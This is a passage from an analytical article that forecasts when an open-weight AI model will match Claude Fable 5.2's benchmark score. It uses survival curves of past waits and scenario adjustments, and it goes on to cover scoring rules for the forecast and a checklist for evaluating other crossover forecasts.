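| 71 | 18 | 94.4% |
| 105 | 16 | 88.5% |
| 116 | 15 | 82.6% |
| 130 | 14 | 76.7% |
| 145 | 12 | 70.3% |
| 172 | 11 | 63.9% |
| 182 | 9 | 56.8% |
| 189 | 8 | 49.7% |
| 220 | 7 | 42.6% |
| 228 | 6 | 35.5% |
| 231 | 5 | 28.4% |
| 243 | 4 | 21.3% |
| 251 | 3 | 14.2% |
| 286 | 2 | 7.1% |
| 497 | 1 | 0% |

The median is day 189, the first day on which the share is half or less. The 80% range runs from day 105, when the share first falls to 90% or less, to day 286, when it first falls to 10% or less. Counting from 5 November, the median date is 13 May 2027 and the range is 18 February to 18 August 2027.

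The median is 189 days both for all the waits and for the 15 finished ones alone. Unfinished waits matter more when a forecaster uses only recent models. Of the five leaders since GPT-5.2 Pro, two have finished waits, with a midpoint of 200 days. The Kaplan-Meier median for all five, which includes the unfinished waits, is 228 days.

The forecast should also account for the 28 days that have already passed without a match. The chance of waiting more than *t* days, given that 28 have passed, is S(t) ÷ S(28). No leader in the table was matched within 28 days, so S(28) is 100% and the forecast stays the same. The adjustment will start to change the forecast in mid-January.

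This curve rests on little evidence. Its standard error at the median is 13 percentage points by the usual formula (Greenwood's), so the true share unmatched after 189 days could easily be 35% or 65%. That formula assumes the 18 waits are independent, but just seven open-weight releases ended the 15 finished waits, and Llama 3.1 405B alone ended four.

One later result provides a check on the choice of index. Replacing Claude Fable 5's unfinished 84-day wait with its 148-day wait on the Progress Index leaves the median at 189 days. Adding Claude Fable 5.1, with a wait of 64 days, also leaves the median unchanged but moves the early end of the range from 18 February to 15 January.

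### The same forecast with private tests and a possible break

*How far behind are open models?* found lags of eight to ten months on private benchmarks. The forecast can use these lags directly because they are already the times open models took to reach a fixed score. The simplest version sets the median at nine months (274 days) and scales the rest of the curve proportionally, giving a range of 152 to 415 days.

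Multiplying 189 days by the ratio of private to public lags, about 1.8, would give 340 days. That probably counts the same effect twice, since Epoch AI's index already includes private tests. Epoch AI still warns that open-weight developers may train more aggressively for benchmarks, so its index could understate their lag.

There is a case for using the longer waits, because matching a score on the Progress Index may be harder than matching one on Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Progress Index, which draws on the company's own tests, together with version 5 of its Intelligence Index, in which 60% of the weight comes from tests with private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader by 3 points under the previous version and by 12 under the new one, with 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was widest on expert-level questions (37% against 68%)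 and on scientific work at the command line (34% against 63%).

The trend could also break. As before, the forecast combines two scenarios, with an assumed 25% chance that a shock to chip supply or publishing policy adds six months (183 days) to the wait.

| Method | Median wait | Median date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quoted lag | 64 days | 8 Jan 2027 | None |
| Past waits | 189 days | 13 May 2027 | 18 Feb to 18 Aug 2027 |
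| Past waits, 25% chance of a break | 231 days | 24 Jun 2027 | 1 Mar 2027 to 13 Jan 2028 |
| Private-benchmark waits | 274 days | 6 Aug 2027 | 6 Apr to 25 Dec 2027 |
| Private-benchmark waits, 25% chance of a break | 335 days | 6 Oct 2027 | 22 Apr 2027 to 5 May 2028 |

The median moves by nearly five months between the second row and the last, and the late end of the range moves by more than eight. The median is most sensitive to the choice of test, while the possible break mainly moves the late end further out.

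Claude Fable 5.2 may also be a harder target than the average leader. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier, fitted to models released up to June 2026, rises by 14 points a year and reaches 167.7 on 5 November, with a 90% prediction interval up to 173.7. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, just above that interval. The trend would reach 174 around mid-April 2027. Kimi K3 was 167 days behind the same trend line when its weights came out, so an open-weight model that stayed that far behind would reach 174 around 29 September 2027. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI refits its scores whenever it adds models, and a one-point change moves the date by about 26 days.

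The large jump argues for a later date, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's quick progress on the Progress Index argues for an earlier one. A reasonable answer lies between the optimistic and pessimistic rows: a median of 24 June 2027 and an 80% range of 1 March 2027 to 13 January 2028. The same curve gives these chances of a match:

| By | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | 22% |
| 30 June 2027 | 54% |
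| 30 September 2027 | 77% |
| 31 December 2027 | 88% |

### A rough chance of overtaking the frontier

An open-weight model overtakes the frontier if it matches the current leader before another closed model replaces that leader. The table of waits can therefore give a first estimate of how likely this is. Seventeen models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, have led and been replaced. Thirteen of them led for 61 days or less, which is shorter than any wait in the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days, o1-mini for 96 and o1 for 104, and the Kaplan-Meier curve gives a 5.6% chance of a match within each of those periods. GPT-4 led for 352 days. The curve gives a 93% chance of a match in that time, but open-weight developers took 497 days.

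Without GPT-4, the average chance per leader is 1%, or 7% a year at about seven new leaders a year. If GPT-4 counts as a normal leader, the average rises to 6.4% and the yearly chance to 37%. Adding Claude Fable 5.1's possible 64-day wait to the record raises the lower yearly estimate from 7% to 13%.

A long halt in closed releases would raise these odds. Assuming the same 10% chance of a halt as before, a length of six months, and a 43% chance that an open-weight model matches the leader in such a halt (the curve's figure for 182 days), the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.43 + 0.9 × 0.07, or about 11%, using the 7% figure for ordinary years. Using the 13% figure instead gives about 16%. A fair estimate for the year to December 2027 is therefore 10 to 15%, well below FutureSearch's 35 to 45% for reaching first place at some point in 2027.

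This number is much less reliable than the date for 368. Nobody has yet seen the event, and the estimate ranges from 7% to 37% depending on whether one model from 2023 is typical. The calculation also treats the leader's time at the top and the wait for a match as independent, although a breakthrough that extends one would probably extend the other. Because both curves are rising, a small change in the pace of either has a large effect. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, according to Globaia. If other closed developers have sped up too and open-weight developers have not, even 10% is too high.

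The choice of index could by itself decide whether the forecast comes true. On 23 October, Willison noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro had come closer to the leader on the Intelligence Index than any previous model that was open-weight or about to be. Four days later, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index, and the gap quadrupled. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored four points higher on the old version, it would have led for only four days, and people would have had to decide whether that counted.

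### Scoring the forecast when the result arrives

The forecaster should write down the test for a match before anyone has a stake in the answer. One workable rule is that an open-weight model matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the first day that anyone can download its weights and its best score on the Progress Index is at least as high as Claude Fable 5.2's on the same version of the index. The rule specifies the best score because Artificial Analysis tests models at several levels of effort and shows the highest score. It requires downloadable weights because Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model eight days before Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face.

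Comparing the two models is safer than waiting for a score of 368 because, as Zhu found, the distances between models on a capability scale can change while their ranking stays the same. The forecaster should also name a substitute index in case the original becomes unusable. Globaia stopped using the Intelligence Index in November because version 5 re-scored only the newest models.

A good scoring rule rewards honesty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *r*. The expected score is

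p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

which is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

Suppose the match comes on 20 May 2027. The four probabilities above (22%, 54%, 77% and 88%) score 0.048, 0.212, 0.053 and 0.014, an average of 0.082. Someone who trusted the 64-day lag and gave 95% by March and 99% for each later date would average 0.226, barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If the match came on 20 February instead, that person would average almost zero, and the more cautious forecast above would average 0.222.

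Analysts can score a range with the interval score, which is the range's width in days plus a penalty for each day the result falls outside it. Lower is better, and for an 80% range the penalty is 10 points a day. The range based only on past waits is 181 days wide, and the one that allows for breaks is 318. If the match comes on 13 May, the narrower range has the better score, 181 to 318. If it comes on 1 November 2027, 75 days after the narrower range ends, that range scores 181 + 750 = 931 and the wider one still scores 318.

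The result of one forecast can't show whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky. A forecaster will learn more by making the same kind of forecast for several closed models, provided the models differ enough in capability that a single open-weight release doesn't resolve every forecast.

### When to revise

The absence of a matching release is also evidence. If no open-weight model has matched Claude Fable 5.2 by 31 March 2027, the median forecast moves from 24 June to 14 July, and the chance that a break is under way rises from 25% to 32%. If none has by 30 September, that chance is 77%, and the forecaster should stop using past waits as a guide.

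Some news should prompt a new forecast straight away:

- A new open-weight leader comes out. If it gains most of the missing 31 points, the remaining wait is probably shorter than the curve implies.
- Officials tighten or relax the rules on renting chips, or a leading developer stops publishing its weights.
- Artificial Analysis changes the Progress Index enough to alter the distance between the two models.

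A new closed leader isn't a reason to revise the date for 368, although it does change the odds of overtaking.

### A checklist for someone else's crossover date

1. Does the forecast name a closed model or score, an index and its version?
2. Is it about matching a fixed level or overtaking the frontier? A confident date for overtaking needs a much better argument.
3. Does the clock stop at the announcement or when people can download the weights?
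4. Did the author start from a quoted lag or from waits for named models? If it was a lag, expect the real date to be later.
5. What happened to the closed models that nobody has matched yet?
6. How many separate open-weight releases lie behind the average? Fifteen waits that end in seven releases are closer to seven pieces of evidence.
7. How far does the date move on private tests?
8. Is there a range, and does it leave room for a break or for no match at all?
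9. Has the author published earlier forecasts that have come due, and how did they score?
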